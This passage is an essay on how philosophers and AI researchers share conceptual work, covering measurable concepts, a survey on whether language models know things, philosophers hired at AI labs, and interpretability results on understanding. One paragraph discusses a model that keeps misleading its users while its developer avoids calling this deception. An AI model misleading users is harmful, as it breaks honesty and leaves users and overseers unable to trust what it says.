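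Chollet and Dwork also gave other people tools they could use without following a philosophical argument, since anyone can run a benchmark or check whether a method satisfies an inequality. Philosophers can provide such tools too, and Harding's criteria for representation come close, but a new definition alone rarely provides one.

*Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that people sustain concepts through continual work, and that a philosopher who improves a concept takes part in that work. It rejects the idea that anyone can design a concept from outside and then put it into use. This view fits Chollet, who was already a machine-learning researcher when he proposed his definition. It fits differential privacy less well, because computer scientists worked out the definition mathematically and people in government then took it up.

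### Concepts that resist measurement

Grote and Huang write that a concept nobody can formalise is unlikely to influence practice. They allow that such a concept may still have value, for example by showing the limits of what mathematics can represent.

There is good evidence that simple formulas can improve on human judgement. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a typical study from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review. Counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after 45-minute interviews, with access to school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The researchers could compare the predictions with the grades students later received. But no later event will show whether a loan decision was fair, so nobody can check a fairness formula this way.

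Researchers often complain that a test measures the wrong thing. Some argue, for example, that classifiers improved on ImageNet, a popular set of labelled photographs, partly by overfitting to that benchmark. To say this, they need an idea of object recognition that goes beyond an ImageNet score. The physicist Percy Bridgman took the demand for measurement to its extreme in 1927, when he wrote that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. If he were right, nobody could make this kind of complaint.

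Grote and Huang, who do not follow Bridgman, warn that a simple statistic can replace the richer idea of justice behind it. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) therefore recommends that people who assess the impact of AI systems use conceptual engineering to connect each metric to a conception they can justify.

Concepts can also spread without an agreed measure. Interpretability researchers constantly use the word "feature" without agreeing on what counts as one, and the idea of attention inspired a new architecture before anyone had measured how closely the mechanism matches human attention. So Grote and Huang's condition applies best to someone who wants to change how researchers evaluate or choose models, and less well to someone who wants to suggest a new design or point out what a metric misses.

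If researchers require every concept to be measurable, they may treat whatever they can't measure as if it didn't exist. A lender with records of only ten black Christian women can't tell whether it treats them worse than other applicants. It should report that it doesn't know, rather than that it found no significant difference.

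## Who should do which part of the work?

To find out whether a model believes what it says, someone has to distinguish belief from similar states, design a test, run it and interpret the results. Philosophers disagree about how many of these jobs they should take on, and the more they take on, the more they and scientists need to learn from each other.

### From under-labourer to research partner

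In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke wrote that with master-builders such as Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle at work, it was ambition enough to be an "under-labourer" who clears the ground and removes some of the rubbish that blocks the way to knowledge. By rubbish he mostly meant obscure terminology. A philosopher does this job when she points out that "feature" can mean either a neuron or the curve it detects. She has to read the research closely enough to find confusions that matter, but she depends on others to act on what she finds.

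The philosopher Hasok Chang proposed "complementary science" in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Scientists have to take many things for granted to get their work done, so they set aside some good questions, and Chang thinks historians and philosophers should pursue those questions. For example, eighteenth-century scientists knew that the temperature at which water boils varies with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, though schools now teach that it is 100°C. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water and then heated it to about 112°C before it boiled. Chang later repeated some of these old experiments to recover knowledge that physicists no longer needed, without asking them to change their thermometers.

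A philosopher could do something similar with an open language model. When Neel Nanda's team turned to proxy tasks, it left open whether networks have canonical units, and someone else could keep investigating that. But Chang's proposal suits a settled science better than interpretability, where researchers are still arguing about what a feature is and haven't set the question aside.

Other philosophers join a research team before it runs the experiment. Robert Long did this for the test in which models predicted each other's behaviour, and Thomas Icard did it for causal abstraction. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, brought in a group of philosophers for a fellowship in 2023. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* gives the philosophers' experience with "imprecise concepts" as a reason for choosing them.

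Finally, scientists can do the philosophy themselves, as Leask and colleagues did when they worked out what it would take for an autoencoder's units to be canonical.

| Arrangement | What the philosopher covers | What philosophers have to do | What researchers have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-labourer | Drawing distinctions, and sometimes interpreting results | Find confusions that affect experiments | Reword their claims and build the distinction into a test |
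| Complementary science | All four stages, on questions that others have set aside | Learn to run experiments | Share models and data |
| Embedded philosopher | Distinctions, design and interpretation, and running tests if able | Learn the team's methods | Involve the philosopher while the plan can still change |
| Scientist as philosopher | None of the stages directly | Write work that scientists can find and use | Read enough to avoid known mistakes |

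Philosophers have also had jobs writing ontologies. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), Tim O'Keefe, who works on ancient philosophy, recalls a year as an "ontological engineer" at Cycorp. This company has long been trying to write common sense into a database as statements of logic. Jon Curtis, who worked there for 20 years, gives an example from the *Peanuts* cartoons:

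hasPets(CharlieBrown, Snoopy)

A program can use Cycorp's database to deduce, for example, that Charlie Brown has a pet. People wrote the database's contents, so philosophers could choose its categories. A neural network forms its categories during training, so a philosopher can only propose what they might be and help test those proposals.

### Could researchers do the philosophy themselves?

Williams and colleagues accept that scientists can contribute to the philosophy of their own field, and cite Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. But they think doing it well takes philosophical training and knowledge of the literature, and that researchers without these may repeat work philosophers have already done. Sutter and colleagues only partly did so, since they would still have had to prove their theorem and train their maps if they had read Putnam.

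Williams and colleagues add that philosophers are often better placed to see the big picture because they don't have to build anything. That distance may help someone question the purpose of a project, but the best examples Williams and colleagues give are of philosophers who found problems by running experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann ran the probes and found that they failed on negated sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald had to inject hundreds of concepts to see how often the models guessed "apple".

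A second objection is that philosophers know too little about models. Williams and colleagues reply that partners need complementary strengths rather than equal expertise, but that philosophers must also learn the techniques and publish where researchers will read them. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes one source of training, a nine-week summer programme in AI and computation for graduate students in ethics and the philosophy of science. Nine weeks of training may be enough to criticise an experiment, but probably not to run one like Lederman and Mahowald's. One commenter on Daily Nous, who was about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, found that most jobs at AI companies required programming skills that the degree had not taught.

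Williams and colleagues recommend that individual researchers join reading groups and send drafts to philosophers. Those with little time can read applied papers that explain how a philosophical idea bears on their work, or go to a philosophy workshop at a machine-learning conference they already attend. Research groups can exchange visitors, run summer schools and supervise students jointly, and funders can require mixed teams. Williams and colleagues also want journals and conferences to find reviewers who know philosophy, and universities to teach technical and philosophical methods together.

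They list these steps in order of ambition but don't say which would help most. Showing a philosopher the plan before collecting any data seems likely to help most for the effort involved. Someone who read Azaria and Mitchell's statements at that stage could have noticed that none contained "not". A laboratory could test whether such advice helps by sending a random half of its plans to a philosopher and comparing how many experiments in each half later needed correction.

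### When does a model know something?

The two groups might choose different concepts if they worked separately. For *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people about what counts as knowledge and whether language models have it. (Four of the five researchers later co-wrote the paper by Williams and colleagues.) About 53 respondents considered themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. They rated their agreement with five definitions of knowledge from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 or 2 counts as disagreeing and 4 or 5 as agreeing.

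| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| a true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| a true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that we can't explain in terms of belief | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, roughly from aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
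| a belief that helps one make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The groups differed more sharply about the models. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent said that language models know things now and 54 per cent said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said that they do and 31 per cent that they don't. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists said yes. Fierro and colleagues conclude that scholars see a potential for models to know "in some sense", a conclusion that fits the computer scientists better than the philosophers.

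They also asked whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. The philosophers were almost evenly split, with 33 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, while 44 per cent of the computer scientists were in favour and 34 per cent against.

The survey included only 38 computer scientists, so each one accounts for 2.6 percentage points of their results. The 10-point difference over justified belief could easily be chance, but the 23-point difference over whether models know things now is less likely to be. The wording may also have affected the answers. In the definition that Fierro and colleagues propose for models, a true belief counts as knowledge only if the model also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. They left this condition out to keep the survey short, so some philosophers may have rejected a cruder definition than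 the one in the paper.

The choice of a definition of knowledge affects what an experimenter would report. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, about platypuses. It said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Whether it knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition.

- By the strict version of true belief, it doesn't, because its other answers imply that platypuses are not mammals.
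- By the definition that requires a justification, it does. When the researchers asked for an explanation, it correctly described what makes an animal a mammal and noted that platypuses lack some of the usual features.
- By the predictive definition, it also does, since "mammals do not lay eggs" gives the right answer for nearly every mammal.

Neither philosophers nor experimenters could safely choose a definition of knowledge alone. The philosophers liked the intellectual virtue definition best, but Fierro and colleagues say that how to test for it in a model is an open question. They suggest, for example, using a probe to see whether the model distinguishes reliable training data from unreliable data. The philosophers mostly rejected the predictive definition, which is close to how researchers already evaluate models. If researchers will adopt a concept only once it is measurable, as Grote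 and Huang argue, philosophers would need an experimenter's help to get their preferred definition adopted. But an experimenter who picked the easiest definition to test might measure something that few people would call knowledge.

### Philosophers at AI companies in 2026

Some AI companies now employ philosophers directly. In June 2026, University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them". Most of these jobs are at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each company employs at least six philosophers, according to a New York Times report that the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita relayed in *Czy AI może mieć moralność?*

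The table shows twelve of the philosophers whom Daily Nous, its commenters and Observer name.

| Reported work | Anthropic | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model character | Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Harvey Lederman | |
| Ethics | | Iason Gabriel |
| Consciousness or AI welfare | | Henry Shevlin, Geoff Keeling |
| No role given | Ben Levinstein, Jackson Kernion | Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini, Julia Haas |

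Some of the jobs are broader than their entries in the table. Lederman announced in July that he would work on "alignment and character", and Shevlin's job also covers relationships between people and AI. Keeling has run workshops at DeepMind to help engineers consider the ethical implications of their work.

Work on character largely means deciding how a model should behave. Carlsmith described his new job as helping to design the character and "constitution" of Claude. The constitution is a document of principles for how Claude should act. Askell led the work on its latest version, which is 78 pages long and came out in January 2026, according to *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Interpretability researchers instead try to find out what happens inside Claude when it acts.

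None of these reports describes a philosopher working on an interpretability team. Observer mentions philosophers "interpreting model behavior", but its examples concern character, ethics and consciousness. Askell and Kernion both co-authored *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 paper on induction heads, so philosophers at Anthropic have had some part in this research. The paper lists more than 20 authors, so authorship alone doesn't show whether they contributed any philosophy.

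Levinstein's job could be relevant, since he helped show why belief probes failed. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that he was giving up a tenured post at the University of Illinois to stay at Anthropic, but did not describe his work there.

### Speed, incentives and "ethics-washing"

Daniel Fogal, who teaches bioethics at New York University, worries that philosophers will have to hurry. Moneywise quotes him as saying that the best philosophy "tends to happen slowly, and not in direct response to market demands". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a related concern from The Atlantic, that the wrong incentives will produce a rush of poor work.

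Some useful philosophy can be done quickly. Levinstein and Herrmann criticised Azaria and Mitchell's probe, and Marks and Tegmark responded with new experiments, all within 2023. But the theory of causation behind causal abstraction took philosophers decades to develop, and it was useful to machine-learning researchers because it already existed. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, told The Economist that philosophy departments are "haemorrhaging" staff to AI companies. If so, the companies may be relying on slow work while hiring the people who would have done more of it.

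The harshest critics accuse AI companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring ethicists to make their products look responsible. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) argues that companies typically want ethicists to approve their latest project and refuse to make any change that would slow development or reduce profits. The Week reports a similar fear from Wired that philosophical research is becoming part of the companies' marketing. On this view, even philosophers who can study what they like ultimately answer to investors.

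Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who once taught Shevlin, told Observer that the companies are hiring good people who "probe the issues", not just publicists. That reasonably defends the people, but the charge is about what the companies do with their advice. Companies could answer it better by listing products they delayed or changed because a philosopher objected. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that critics can also deceive themselves, because attacking AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

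Commercial pressure could affect how interpretability researchers define terms, for example whether they define deception as requiring an intention. Under that definition, the developer of a model that keeps misleading its users can truthfully report that nobody has found deception, because nobody has established that the model has intentions. There are good philosophical arguments for this definition, but a company also has a financial reason to prefer it, and a philosopher on its staff may find it hard to judge the arguments independently of that interest.

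Employment can also restrict what people publish, or at least give readers reason to wonder whether it has. Carlsmith shared the post about his move with communications staff at Anthropic and at his previous employer before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. His sharing it isn't evidence that anyone asked him to change it.

Researchers can reduce these risks by fixing their definitions before they see the results and by letting outsiders check the work. Anthropic, for example, published outside commentaries on its global workspace paper. But few outsiders know enough to do this. Lederman, one of the main critics of Anthropic's experiment on injected thoughts, announced that he was joining the company. He may be just as critical from inside, and he plans to keep teaching at New York University, but someone else will now have to provide independent criticism.

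### What interpretability can do for philosophy

Philosophers can also learn from interpretability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use interpretability results to revise the concept of understanding. They begin with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and distinguish three levels of understanding.

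At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Only that bridge produced the feature's strongest responses. When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself".

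At the next level, a model connects concepts into facts and tracks them as they change. The network for the board game Othello was trained only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". Researchers could still read the state of all 64 squares from its activations with near-perfect accuracy, and when they altered the activations for a square, the network produced moves that fitted the altered board.

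At the highest level, "principled" understanding, a model finds the rule behind the facts. The best example is a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right as well. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full turn. To add 55 and 71, it rotates by 55 steps and then by 71 more:

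55 + 71 = 126 = one full turn + 13 steps

The answer is therefore 13, and the network never needs a separate step for subtracting 113.

Large language models usually work less tidily. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used several mechanisms at once. One estimated that the answer was around 92, while others computed its last digit, 5, or its last two digits, 95, and together they gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz report that models also recall facts and play Othello by combining many rough rules, some of which apply only in particular situations.

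Parsimony may not be necessary for every kind of understanding. A long tradition in philosophy holds that the deepest understanding explains many facts with few principles, and some people conclude that a model with a thousand rough rules does not understand. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that parsimony matters to us because we can't hold a thousand rules in mind at once. A language model can use that many.

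The experiments alone could not have established that the models understand, because someone who thinks understanding must be parsimonious can accept every result and still deny it. But the results gave the philosophers a reason to ask what parsimony is for, since before language models there was no obvious example of a system that did so well without it.

Their answer may be too quick, because parsimony could also help a system handle new cases. The network that learned to add on a circle generalised only when the researchers penalised large weights, which pushed it towards a simpler method. Beckmann and Queloz also mention research on logical reasoning in which a model had a circuit that correctly followed the form of an argument, but cruder mechanisms that responded to the argument's content overwhelmed that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises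 were implausible, such as "all apples are vegetations".

Experimenters could test whether parsimony helps networks generalize by training some with a few general mechanisms and others with many narrow ones, all performing equally well on familiar problems, and then giving them unfamiliar problems. If the networks with many narrow mechanisms did consistently worse, philosophers would have a reason, unrelated to the limits of human memory, to keep parsimony in the concept of understanding.
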